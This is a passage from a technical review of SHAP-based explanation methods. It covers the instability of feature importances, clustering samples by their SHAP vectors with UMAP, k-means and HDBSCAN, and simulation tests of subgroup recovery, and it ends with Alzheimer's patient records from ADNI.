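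For one model on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, a run over 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days. That is a long time for a whole dataset, but five runs for a single applicant would take only about 48 seconds, which is short when a lender has to justify refusing a loan.

Instability from retraining costs more to reduce. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the feature importances of at least 25 models. In simulated data this brought changes of order between correlated features below 1%. On the breast cancer data, perimeter and area still changed order 30% of the time with averages of 25 models. The rate was zero with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so this is weak evidence. Their formula for the number of models needed to keep changes of order to 5% is

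$$M=\left\lceil 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\right\rceil,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference in importance between two features and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. If $\sigma$ is five times $\Delta$, it takes 68 models. A cheaper option, which they also recommend, is to report the total importance of a group of correlated features and not rank the features within it.

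Averaging SHAP values across retrained models suits a researcher who wants to know which features good models tend to use, but Alice needs an explanation of the one model that rejected her loan application. Retrained models can show only whether an equally accurate model would have approved the loan or led to a different explanation.

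## How samples are clustered by their SHAP values

A clustering algorithm groups samples that are close together, usually measuring closeness on the raw features, such as age and test results. SHAP-based clustering measures closeness on the SHAP vectors instead, so each group should contain samples that received similar predictions for similar reasons.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier uses an X-ray score and a blood test, and four patients have the following SHAP values in log-odds.

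| Patient | X-ray | Blood test | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| D | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

All four have the same prediction, 2.0 above the average, but their SHAP vectors differ. The distance between A and B is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}=0.14$, while the distance between A and C is $\sqrt{1.6^2+1.6^2}=2.26$. C and D are also 0.14 apart. Clustering them into two groups would put A with B, whose predictions depend mostly on the X-ray, and C with D, whose predictions depend mostly on the blood test.

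### Where the idea came from

Before the name SHAP existed, Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, plotted explanations of predictions for many people side by side, sorted so that similar ones were next to each other. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, grouped the explanations and called this "supervised clustering". Ordinary clustering uses no labels, but here the labels influence the clusters indirectly, because the model learned from them.

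*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) applied the method to 2,000 people in census data. It used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every sample in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. At each stage, the paper measured $R^2$, the share of the variance in the model's output explained by the group averages. $R^2$ falls from 1, when every sample is its own group, to 0, when all samples are in one group. It stayed higher with SHAP values than with an older attribution method for trees. However, a high $R^2$ shows only that the members of a group have similar outputs. Merging A, B, C and D into one group would not lower it, because their outputs are identical.

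Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Clusters in Explanation Space*, proposed using the method to find subtypes of a disease. A classifier learns to separate ill people from healthy ones, and the researcher then clusters its explanations. Schulz and colleagues expected subtypes to appear as clusters because each may differ from health in its own way, so the classifier would need different features to recognise it. Cooper, Doyle and Bourke (2021), in *Supervised Clustering for Subgroup Discovery*, added a step that reduces the number of dimensions before clustering. They divided 2,479 people with COVID-19 into 16 groups by their symptoms and described the groups with simple rules. Cohen, Huan and Ni (2023), in *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis*, used a similar method on industrial faults. Lin and Fukuyama (2025) applied the method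 to models with more than two classes and devised a new plot for comparing the groups.

### From the classifier to the SHAP vectors

Lin and Fukuyama begin by training a classifier and calculating SHAP values. To avoid explaining samples that a model was trained on, they divide the data into parts called folds, train a model on all the folds but one, and calculate SHAP values for the samples in the remaining fold. They do this for each fold, then repeat the process with new random folds and average each sample's SHAP vectors. With five folds and ten repeats, for example, they train 50 models, ten of which contribute to each sample's average.

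Holding out samples matters because a flexible model can partly memorise its training data. Even if the labels were random, the model's outputs for the training samples would tend to match the labels. Each sample's SHAP values add up to its output, so the clusters could reflect only memorised labels.

The disadvantage is that the SHAP vectors now come from different models. In the copied-feature example, one fold's model might be $f=x_1$ and another's $f=x_2$. Two patients with identical records could then have the SHAP vectors $(0.5,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$, which are 0.71 apart. Averaging each patient's vectors over many repeats would bring both close to $(0.25,0.25)$ if the two models were equally common. This would remove the false difference between the patients, but the averaged vector would describe neither model.

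The next steps are to plot the SHAP vectors in two dimensions, cluster them, and use the raw features to interpret each group.

### How SHAP distances differ from raw distances

Distances between raw feature values depend on the units of measurement. Two patients who differ by 10 kilograms are 10 units apart in weight, or 10,000 units if the database uses grams. SHAP values are all in the units of the model's output, so a difference of 1 in the SHAP value for weight is comparable to a difference of 1 in the SHAP value for age. If the output is in log-odds, an increase of 1 in either SHAP value multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

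Scaling each raw feature to a variance of 1 puts them all on a common scale, but useless features then count as much as useful ones. Suppose there are 100 independent features and the classifier needs only two. The expected squared distance between two random patients is 2 per feature, or 200 in total, and 196 of that comes from the 98 irrelevant features. If the classifier ignores those features, their interventional SHAP values are all zero and add nothing to the distance. Real classifiers fit some noise, so the values are usually small but not zero. Rescaling every feature's SHAP values to a variance of 1 before clustering would undo this advantage, because irrelevant features would again count as much as useful ones.

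The distances also depend on the label. A classifier for pneumonia and a classifier for heart disease will give the same patients different SHAP vectors, and the patients may form different groups. This helps when the label is closely related to the researcher's question, but it can also hide subtypes. Suppose two forms of pneumonia differ only in a genetic variant that does not help to separate ill people from healthy ones. The classifier gains no accuracy by using the variant, so clustering the SHAP vectors would not separate the two forms, though clustering the raw data might. Clustering SHAP vectors can also create misleading groups. If the classifier relies on a hospital's X-ray marker, for example, it can produce a group of patients who have nothing in common except the hospital.

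### Choosing which SHAP values to cluster

**Signed or absolute values.** Schulz and colleagues, Lin and Fukuyama, and the earlier papers by Lundberg and Lee all keep the signs of the SHAP values. Taking absolute values groups patients by which features matter to their predictions, regardless of whether those features raise or lower the risk. A healthy patient with values of −1.8 and −0.2 would then look identical to patient A, although their signed vectors are 3.62 apart. Absolute values can help show which tests the model relies on for different patients, but they are unsuitable for finding subtypes of a disease.

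**Log-odds or probabilities.** Clustering on SHAP values in log-odds can exaggerate differences between patients whose risk is already very high, because adding 2 to their log-odds hardly changes their probability. Clustering on SHAP values in probabilities can separate patients whose X-rays have the same effect on the log-odds. Suppose the X-ray and the blood test each add 4 to the log-odds when positive, and the background patient has log-odds of 0. In log-odds, the SHAP value of a positive X-ray is 4, whatever the blood test shows. In probabilities, it is 0.48 if only the X-ray is positive and 0.25 if both tests are, because the probability has little room left to rise.

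If there are three classes, each feature has three SHAP values for each patient, one per class. Lin and Fukuyama flatten these into a single list per patient, so 39 features give 117 values. Clustering the values for one class alone is simpler, but it can group together patients for whom the model ranks the other classes differently.

Flattening can create differences between samples that don't affect their predicted probabilities. A model with several classes typically computes one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If fever adds 1 to all three scores for one patient and nothing for another, fever alone puts their flattened vectors $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ apart, although it affects neither patient's probabilities. An analyst can prevent this by subtracting each feature's average over the classes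 from its value for each class.

**All samples or one prediction.** For a single output and $d$ features, the distance between two SHAP vectors from the same model satisfies

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\sqrt d}.$$

Samples with very different predictions cannot have similar SHAP values, so clustering all the samples at once may do little more than separate the ill from the healthy. *Uncovering Clinical Risk Factors and Predicting Severe COVID-19 Cases* (Wong, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) instead clustered patients with severe disease separately from the others. It selected these patients by their actual outcome, so the group included some to whom the model had assigned a low risk. Selecting patients by their prediction is better for studying why a model makes a particular prediction.

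Patients in the same predicted class can differ in how strong the prediction is. A patient with SHAP values of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same proportions as patient A but is 0.91 away from A, much farther than B is. Restricting the analysis to a narrow range of predictions makes the groups more likely to differ in the reasons for their predictions.

### Reducing the dimensions with PCA or UMAP

A SHAP vector with 117 values can't be plotted directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most and plots the samples along the first two. The four patients above need only one direction, because each patient's SHAP values sum to 2.0. The patients therefore lie on a straight line, and their positions along it preserve every distance between them. With real data, the plot loses some information, and two groups that differ only in a third direction will overlap.

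UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is designed to keep each sample near its closest neighbours. It first links every sample to a chosen number of nearest neighbours, with stronger links to the closer ones. It then places the samples in a plane and moves them step by step, pulling linked samples together and pushing others apart, until the links in the plane resemble the original ones. Cohen and colleagues describe three main settings: the number of neighbours, how tightly samples may be packed, and the number of dimensions in the result. Raising the number of neighbours shifts the emphasis from fine detail to the overall shape of the data.

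UMAP often shows clear groups where PCA shows a blur, but Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, warn that UMAP can split data into too many clusters and create structures that aren't in the data. This can happen because UMAP links each sample to its nearest neighbours even if they are far away, so it does not preserve how densely the samples are packed. If patients form one continuous cloud with a slightly thinner region in the middle, few links may cross that region, and UMAP can pull the two sides apart until they look like separate groups. The distance between two groups in the plot may also be meaningless.

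UMAP involves randomness, so its output changes between runs. Cohen and colleagues applied it to features from 59,077 images of semiconductor measurements and clustered the result. The share of images that fell outside every cluster varied from 2% to 7%. The groupings otherwise agreed well, with a normalised mutual information above 0.90, where 1 means identical. Agreement between runs is necessary for the groups to be real but doesn't prove that they are, since UMAP may split a continuous cloud of points at the same sparse region every time.

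The choice of dimension-reduction method can affect the clusters more than the random seed does. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) compared the clusters found after different dimension-reduction methods, though not specifically on SHAP values. Most pairs of methods had an adjusted Rand index of around 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is therefore safer to cluster the full SHAP vectors and use UMAP only to plot them. Analysts have little reason to trust a group that appears only after UMAP.

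False groups can also come from the classifier. A decision tree has a limited number of splits, so it can produce only a limited number of different SHAP vectors. If a tree's only split is at age 50, people aged 51 and 80 have the same SHAP vector, but someone aged 49 has a different one. Clustering would find two sharply separated groups, even though age varies smoothly. In Lin and Fukuyama's 2026 experiments, the SHAP vectors of single trees formed clusters that matched the trees' leaves. XGBoost adds up many trees, which makes the jumps between SHAP vectors smaller, but the vectors still tend to cluster because of the tree structure. On the Alzheimer's data, XGBoost's SHAP vectors formed many subgroups within each diagnosis, whereas those of a neural network showed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease.

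### Grouping the samples with k-means or HDBSCAN

The k-means algorithm sorts samples into a number of groups, $k$, chosen in advance. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each sample to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats until nothing changes. With $k=2$, the centres for the four patients end up at $(1.75,0.25)$ and $(0.25,1.75)$. The algorithm assigns every sample to a group, even a sample far from all the centres, and it works best when the groups are round and similar in size. Wong and colleagues used a sparse version, which also selects the features that best separate the groups and can ignore the rest.

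UMAP plots often contain long or irregular shapes that don't suit k-means. Spotify's *Recursive Embedding and Clustering* (2023) shows a plot with six clearly visible groups, but k-means with $k=6$ divided the points differently. HDBSCAN (Hierarchical Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise) recovered groups much closer to the visible ones.

HDBSCAN looks for regions where samples are dense. It first measures each sample's distance to its nearest neighbours, which is larger where samples are sparse. It then treats any two samples as at least as far apart as the larger of their two neighbour distances, which moves isolated samples away from the rest. Next, it connects all the samples with the shortest possible set of links and removes the links one by one, longest first. When a removal leaves two large enough pieces, HDBSCAN counts them as separate clusters. It treats samples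 in smaller pieces as noise. Of these clusters, it normally keeps the ones that last longest as links are removed.

The shortest set of links connecting the four patients joins A to B (0.14), C to D (0.14) and B to D (1.98). Removing the longest link leaves the two expected pairs, which count as clusters if the minimum cluster size is two, but not if it is three.

Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN can leave unusual patients out of every group. These patients are worth examining separately because they may have rare conditions or errors in their records. Cohen and colleagues found that some of the images their algorithm left out were anomalous. HDBSCAN relies on density, which UMAP does not preserve. When researchers apply HDBSCAN after UMAP, as Cohen and colleagues did, some of the dense regions it finds may be artifacts of UMAP.

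### Choosing the number of groups

A common guide for k-means is the silhouette index, which compares a sample's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other group, $b$:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

For patient A, $a=0.14$ and $b=2.19$, so $s=0.94$, close to the maximum of 1. The analyst averages $s$ over all samples for several values of $k$ and chooses the $k$ with the highest average. Using this index, Wong and colleagues chose two groups for patients with severe COVID-19 and three for those who died.

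The index is undefined for a single group because it compares groups with each other. Choosing the number of groups by this index therefore always gives at least two, even when the patients form a continuous cloud. The gap statistic can help because it compares the tightness of the groups with the tightness expected in data that have no groups. Wong and colleagues used it to decide how many features to select, but not to test whether one group was enough.

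The number of groups is sometimes just a software default. R Documentation's *SHAPclust* describes a function that clusters SHAP values with k-means and makes four groups unless the user asks for a different number. A paper that reports four subtypes found with this function should explain why there are four.

HDBSCAN can be run without specifying the number of clusters, but its settings affect how many it finds. The main settings are the minimum cluster size and the number of neighbours used to estimate the density around each sample. For the semiconductor images, Cohen and colleagues set these to 20 and 1,800, and chose the large second value to get fewer clusters. Lin and Fukuyama found in a simulation that they could justify either four or five clusters. Researchers should therefore report how the clusters change over a range of settings.

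### Going back to the raw features

SHAP values show which features set a group apart, but not the members' actual test results. A SHAP value of 1.8 for a blood test could come from a very high result or, if both extremes are dangerous, from a very low one. Lin and Fukuyama therefore compare the groups' average raw values in a heat map.

Short rules are another way to describe a group. Cohen and colleagues allowed each rule at most two conditions on the original features, chosen from the ten features with the largest average absolute Shapley values. For data on engine failures, the rules described 12 of 16 clusters with a precision above 0.85, meaning that more than 85% of the samples that fitted a rule belonged to its cluster. Such rules make a group easy to recognise, but even a perfect rule, such as "over 50" for one of the groups in the decision-tree example, doesn't show that the group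 is a natural one.

Significance tests have the same limitation. Wong and colleagues plotted only the features whose SHAP values differed significantly between clusters. This is a reasonable way to shorten a plot, but the algorithm had used the same SHAP values to form the clusters, so significant differences were almost inevitable. Similarly, if a researcher divides people into a taller and a shorter half, the average heights of the halves will differ significantly even though no gap separates the two groups.

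### The waterfall plot for several classes

An ordinary waterfall plot shows one output, so explaining three classes would take three plots. Lin and Fukuyama's version shows all the classes together by drawing each explanation as a path. Each feature's SHAP values for the different classes form an arrow, and the plot joins the arrows end to end, starting with the longest. As in the ordinary plot, the path runs from the average output to the prediction. To compare clusters, Lin and Fukuyama first average the SHAP vectors within each cluster, so that each cluster has one path.

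Suppose the classifier now distinguishes pneumonia, heart failure and good health. The table gives average SHAP values for pneumonia and heart failure, in that order. The pneumonia values are the averages from the four patients.

| Cluster | X-ray | Blood test | End of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.75, −0.2 | 0.25, −0.8 | 2, −1 |
| C and D | 0.25, −0.2 | 1.75, −0.8 | 2, −1 |

The path for A and B starts at $(0,0)$, follows the X-ray arrow to $(1.75,-0.2)$, and then the blood-test arrow to $(2,-1)$. The path for C and D follows the blood-test arrow first, to $(1.75,-0.8)$, and ends at the same point. The plot shows two groups that reach the same prediction by different paths.

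With more than two classes, the paths have too many dimensions to draw. Plotting only two classes keeps the axes easy to read but omits the other classes. PCA keeps as much of the variation as two dimensions can, although each axis is then a mixture of classes. Lin and Fukuyama consider PCA more reliable than UMAP for showing how the clusters relate to one another, because it does not bend or tear the data.

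The plot can mislead if the clustering is wrong, because an average can hide differences within a group. If an algorithm grouped patients A and C together, their average SHAP values for pneumonia would be 1 for the X-ray and 1 for the blood test. On the plot, it would look as if the model gave both tests equal weight, which is not true for either patient.

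## Tests of SHAP-based clustering where the true subgroups are known

Nobody knows the correct subgroups in most patient data, so researchers can't use such data to check whether SHAP-based clustering has found them. They can instead test the method on simulated data, where they define the subgroups. They can also take data with several known classes, merge some of them before training the classifier, and see whether the clusters recover the original classes.

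### A class with two routes to it

Lin and Fukuyama simulated 1,500 samples with ten features, each spread evenly and independently between −5 and 5. Their 2025 simulation has three classes. Class 3 always has a score of 0, and the scores of Classes 1 and 2 are

$$f_1=4\,(x_1x_2+x_1+x_2)+r_1,$$

$$f_2=4\,(x_1x_2-x_1-x_2)+r_2.$$

$r_1$ and $r_2$ are two different weighted sums of the other eight features. The weights are random draws from a standard normal distribution, so these features usually matter much less than the first two. The probability of Class 1 is $e^{f_1}/(1+e^{f_1}+e^{f_2})$, the probability of Class 2 is $e^{f_2}/(1+e^{f_1}+e^{f_2})$, and Class 3 has the remaining probability. The simulation picks each sample's label at random with these probabilities.

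The table shows four samples and omits the minor features. The last column gives the exact SHAP values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the Class 1 score, computed with all possible samples as the background.

| $x_1$, $x_2$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Most likely class | SHAP values for $f_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 60 | 12 | 1 | 30, 30 |
| −3, −3 | 12 | 60 | 2 | 6, 6 |
| 3, −3 | −36 | −36 | 3 | −6, −30 |
| −3, 3 | −36 | −36 | 3 | −30, −6 |

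The last two samples have identical scores, but their SHAP values are reversed. SHAP-based clustering should therefore divide Class 3 into two groups. The signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are only a rough guide to the class. At $(5,-0.5)$, for example, $f_1$ is 8, so the sample probably belongs to Class 1. If the minor features are ignored, about a quarter of the samples with opposite signs fall outside Class 3.

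A UMAP plot of the raw data showed no meaningful clusters. Lin and Fukuyama then trained an XGBoost model, which classified 90% of 450 test samples correctly, and clustered the SHAP values with HDBSCAN, which found four clusters. On average, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were both positive in one cluster, both negative in another, and opposite in sign in the other two. Accuracy is a poor guide to explanations, as the gene models showed, although Lin and Fukuyama take it as a sign that the model's explanations are reliable. Here the clusters can instead be checked against the formulas, which Lin and Fukuyama did with plots of cluster averages. They did not report how many individual samples were in the right cluster.

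Lin and Fukuyama also suggest that the cluster with two positive values could be two clusters, one with large negative values of $x_9$ and the other with slightly positive values on average. They present this as evidence that the method can detect even a minor feature. But $x_9$ is spread evenly between −5 and 5, and its effect on each score is proportional to its value, so there is no natural place to divide the samples. The clustering detected a real effect of $x_9$, but not a subgroup that existed in the simulation.

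The simulated features have no gaps, so the gaps between the four main clusters also need explaining. The exact SHAP values for $f_1$ are $4x_1+2x_1x_2$ and $4x_2+2x_1x_2$, which vary smoothly with the features. SHAP vectors calculated from the two true scores would form one continuous sheet, densest in the middle, where all four sign patterns meet. The gaps must therefore come from the trained classifier or from the methods used to plot and cluster its SHAP values. The classifier is a likely source because it learns only from the labels, which are almost certain away from the class boundaries. It can be accurate with scores that jump at each boundary and then level off. The two halves of Class 3 are a more natural division, since they touch only near the point where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both zero.

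Lin and Fukuyama repeated the simulation in 2026 with three kinds of classifier. A decision tree was 89% accurate, XGBoost 94% and a neural network 96%. The SHAP vectors from all three formed the four main clusters. When they clustered one model's SHAP vectors and marked the same groups on the other models' plots, the points in each group stayed close together. So the main result does not depend on using XGBoost.

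The decision tree's leaves also produced many clusters of a few samples each, although the simulation contains no such subgroups. A researcher who had only this tree and did not know the formulas might have reported these clusters as rare subtypes.

### Hiding known classes from the classifier

Schulz, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring disease subtypes from clusters in explanation space*, the published version of the 2019 paper on disease subtypes, used four datasets with known classes:

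- Synthetic data with 50 features and 16 classes, each forming one cluster at a corner of a four-dimensional cube.
- Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing.
- Brain scans of 10,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, summarised as 164 measurements of grey and white matter. The classes are four age groups of equal size.
- The activity of 60,498 genes in tumours from 8,500 people, in the Cancer Genome Atlas. The classes are six immune subtypes of the tumours.

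In every dataset except the brain scans, they merged the first three classes into one class and the remaining classes into another. For the brain scans, they merged the youngest and oldest groups into one class and the two middle groups into the other. They trained a random forest to tell the two merged classes apart, using only the merged labels. They then calculated SHAP values and used hierarchical clustering to look for the original classes.

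They measured success by adjusted mutual information:

$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac12(H_1+H_2)-\mathbb{E}[I]}.$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a sample's cluster reduces uncertainty about its true class. $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average value of $I$ for random groupings with the same group sizes, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ measure the uncertainty in each grouping by itself. A score of about 0 means the clusters match the true classes no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect match.

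| Dataset | Raw features | SHAP vectors | SHAP vectors after t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| UK Biobank brain scans | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Cancer gene activity | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

SHAP vectors did better than raw features on every dataset, with an average gain of 0.45. The cancer result is the most impressive, because the data are real and the classes matter to doctors. The clothing result is harder to judge because the raw features scored only 0.00. The first three classes are T-shirts, trousers and pullovers, and trousers have such a different outline that even a crude grouping of the raw pixels should score higher. Some of the gain may therefore reflect an unusually poor result for the raw features.

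The brain-scan result is weak. Two equal clusters that sorted 72% of people correctly into two equal groups would score about 0.15, and guessing would sort 50% correctly. Yet Schulz and colleagues name the brain scans as one of their main successes and describe the subtypes as easy to see in a plot. The test should have been favourable, because the hidden groups were the youngest and oldest quarters of the participants, with nobody in between. The score may be low because the random forest could not reliably distinguish these people from the middle groups, which would make the SHAP values mostly noise. Schulz and colleagues did not report the random forest's accuracy.

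The last column shows the results when Schulz and colleagues reduced the vectors to two dimensions before clustering, using t-SNE, a plotting method that, like UMAP, tries to keep neighbours together. The score rose by 0.13 on average, but about three quarters of that improvement came from the synthetic data, and the brain-scan score fell. They also tried two other methods, PCA and Isomap, but the only gain for SHAP vectors was a small one with Isomap on the cancer data. These results give little reason to reduce the dimensions before clustering real patients.

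Schulz and colleagues merged the classes in only one way for each dataset, and they chose that way for simplicity and ease of plotting. There are 120 ways to choose three kinds of clothing out of ten, and some choices might be much harder than others. For example, a classifier could recognise T-shirts and pullovers by the same pixels, which would make their SHAP vectors difficult to separate.

### Planting three subtypes of a disease

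Zheng, Allam and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning*, simulated 3,000 patients with 30 independent features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Four rules defined one healthy group and three disease subtypes.

| Group | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| α | healthy | $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all below 0 |
| β | ill | $x_{12}$ is above 0.5, and so is $x_{10}$ or $x_{11}$ |
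| γ | ill | $x_{13}$ is above 0.5, but $x_{10}$ and $x_{14}$ are not |
| δ | ill | $x_{16}$ is above 0.5, but $x_{10}$ and $x_{15}$ are not |

The three subtypes share $x_{10}$, and 20 of the 30 features are irrelevant. Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels "healthy" and "ill" and applied hierarchical clustering to the SHAP values. In each cluster, all or nearly all patients belonged to the correct subtype. The features with the largest SHAP values in each subtype also matched those in that subtype's rule. Clustering the raw features did not separate the subtypes.

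Unlike adjusted mutual information, this measure is not corrected for chance, and splitting clusters can raise it. If every patient had a separate cluster, it would always be 100%. But with one cluster per subtype, values near 100% are good evidence that the clustering recovered the subtypes.

If the features are drawn at random, about 53% of patients fit none of the four rules, and about a fifth of those who fit γ also fit δ. The main article does not explain how Zheng and colleagues handled these patients. Near-perfect recovery would be easiest if every patient in the dataset fitted exactly one rule. Real patients often have features of several subtypes or of none, so a clustering method would probably do worse on them.

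The comparison with raw features is also less informative than it looks, because clustering all the raw features was bound to fail in both simulations. Independent, normally distributed features form a single cloud with no clusters, and the evenly spread features in Lin and Fukuyama's simulation have none either. Clustering only the raw features that the classifier relied on would be a harder comparison, and would show whether the SHAP values add anything beyond identifying the relevant features. Another would be to train a short decision tree on the same labels, since the rules in Zheng and colleagues' simulation are already close to the branches of a tree.

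### Subgroups that the classifier does not need

In all these experiments, the label depends on the hidden subgroups. A classifier can't identify Class 3 in Lin and Fukuyama's simulation without learning both combinations of signs, and it can't identify all of Zheng and colleagues' ill patients without learning three different rules. The SHAP values should then reflect these separate patterns. The experiments confirm that clustering can recover the subgroups in such cases, but they do not show how often the subtypes of real diseases differ in this way.

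A subgroup that does not affect the label should disappear from the SHAP values, as with the genetic variant in the earlier pneumonia example. None of the simulations included such a subgroup, but the Alzheimer's records that Lin and Fukuyama studied in 2025 provide a partial test. In a plot of the raw data, people with normal cognition formed two groups according to how many copies they had of APOE e4, a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's disease. Both groups fell into the same SHAP cluster. This is expected because, in these records, having more copies went with Alzheimer's disease but did not distinguish normal cognition from mild impairment. But a researcher studying how the variant affects healthy people would have lost the most relevant grouping in the data.

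SHAP-based clustering can also fail to find groups that differ in their true label, if the classifier has not learned the difference. Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues (2022), in *On the Suitability of SHAP Explanations for Refining Classifications*, tested whether clusters could separate a classifier's correct alarms from its false ones. This would help, for example, a bank whose staff must check every transaction that a model marks as fraudulent. The researchers trained a gradient-boosting classifier on each of three public datasets and a private fraud dataset, and clustered the samples with k-means.

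| Dataset | AMI, raw features | AMI, SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.004 | 0.084 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| German Credit | −0.010 | 0.030 |
| Bank fraud | 0.047 | −0.017 |

The SHAP clusters hardly separated correct alarms from false ones, and on the fraud data they did worse than clusters of the raw features. The scores are low partly because k-means made five or six clusters although there were only two kinds of alarm, and such extra divisions lower adjusted mutual information. But the clusters also scored at most 0.172 on homogeneity, which extra divisions do not lower and which is 1 if no cluster contains both kinds of alarm. Arslan and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this test and others that SHAP values are useful for telling correct alarms from false ones.

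The poor result makes sense because a false alarm is a sample that the classifier mistook for a positive one, so whatever could have distinguished it from true positives had too little influence on the prediction. SHAP values divide that prediction among the features and can't add information that the classifier did not use. The same would apply to a disease subtype that a diagnostic model recognises poorly.

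### Data with no subgroups

Even a method that recovers every planted subgroup may find subgroups where there are none. *Clusters that are not there* (2024) defines a false positive in clustering as finding several clusters in data with no separate groups. To measure how often this happens with SHAP-based clustering, a researcher could simulate many datasets without subgroups, train a classifier on each, cluster the SHAP vectors, and count how often the method finds more than one cluster. No such test of SHAP-based clustering of samples appears to have been published. The existing simulations can't replace it, since a method that found four clusters in every dataset would have passed Lin and Fukuyama's test.

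Some results suggest that false positives could be common. Arslan and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the number of clusters. Mean shift produced only one cluster from the SHAP values for the home-equity loans, and affinity propagation produced only one for German Credit. The researchers chose the third, the elbow method, because it gave more than one cluster for every dataset. This method picks the number beyond which adding clusters makes them only slightly tighter. It divided the home-equity loans into six clusters and German Credit into five. The researchers were comparing the clusters with known labels, but a study looking for new subtypes could split a single group into several in the same way.

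Researchers in psychiatry have tested for false clusters in ordinary patient data. *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* compared the real clusters with those in data simulated from a single normal distribution with the same averages and correlations. For each number of clusters from two to ten, the researchers simulated 1,000 datasets and counted how many had a higher silhouette index than the real dataset. They did the same with 1,000 datasets in which they shuffled each measurement among the patients. *Investigating data-driven biological subtypes of psychiatric disorders using specification-curve analysis* repeated its whole set of clustering analyses on 500 datasets without clusters, and treated the real result as evidence of subtypes only if it fell outside the range of results from these datasets.

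*Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) compared several tests on 100 simulated datasets with correlated features but no clusters. Three tests never found clusters, while two found them in 89 and 98 of the datasets. Such false positives are a concern for SHAP vectors, whose values can be correlated because interacting features share credit. For hierarchical clustering, which both Schulz and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues used, *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) offers a more conservative test. In simulations with only one group, its false positive rate was generally below the 5% threshold.

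Applying such a test directly to the SHAP vectors would not be enough. For the decision tree that splits only at age 50, a test that compared the SHAP vectors with a normal distribution would correctly detect clusters, but they would come from the tree rather than the disease. The researcher would need to simulate patients without subgroups, give them labels that depend smoothly on their features, and repeat every step from training onwards. A single decision tree would almost certainly produce clusters even for these patients, but it is much harder to predict how often XGBoost or a neural network would.

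Studies more often check whether the clusters are stable. *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes*, a study of women with migraine, repeated its SHAP-based clustering on 1,000 resamples of the patients. Stable clusters can still be false, as with repeated runs of UMAP. The migraine study also repeated the clustering on only the women in a narrow age range, to see whether the groups reflected more than a gradual effect of age. This is a better check, but it can only rule out a gradual effect that the researchers have thought of.

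*Response to: Significance and stability of deep learning-based identification of subtypes within major psychiatric disorders* questions whether a general test for false clusters is possible, because there is no universal definition of a cluster and so no agreed definition of data without clusters. A test based on a normal distribution assumes that each real group follows one, and that assumption would itself need testing. This is a good reason not to treat a significant result as proof of a subtype, but it is a weaker objection to simulations, where the researcher can define "no subgroups" exactly. For instance, the features could come from one normal distribution, and the log-odds of disease could be a weighted sum of them. Exact interventional SHAP values would then be rescaled copies of the features and form a single cloud, so any division into separate groups would be a false positive.

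## SHAP clusters in patient records, where no true grouping is known

Researchers who cluster real patients have no known subgroups to check against, so they have to rely on other evidence, such as whether the clusters reappear in new patients and whether they predict anything the researchers did not build into them. Lin and Fukuyama's clustering of Alzheimer's records shows how easily two plausible subgroups can arise for reasons other than a true grouping.

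### Two groups of Alzheimer's patients

The records come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), an observational study launched in 2003 that collects brain scans, genetic data and memory test results. In their 2025 analysis, Lin and Fukuyama used 39 features of 2,422 patients. Their XGBoost model classified each patient as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. It correctly classified 93% of the 727 test patients and 85% of the 123 who had Alzheimer's.

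The SHAP vectors formed seven clusters, three of them made up mainly of Alzheimer's patients. Two of these three, Clusters 2 and 5, had almost the same average prediction, but the model relied mostly on the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) in Cluster 2 and more on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) in Cluster 5. For the CDR, a clinician interviews the patient and a care partner and rates six areas, including memory and problem-solving. The MMSE is a test of 11 questions on abilities such as orientation, attention, recall and language.

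| Average SHAP value towards Alzheimer's | Cluster 2 | Cluster 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CDR (sum of the six ratings) | 1.91 | 0.57 |
| MMSE | 0.22 | 1.21 |
| Both together | 2.13 | 1.78 |

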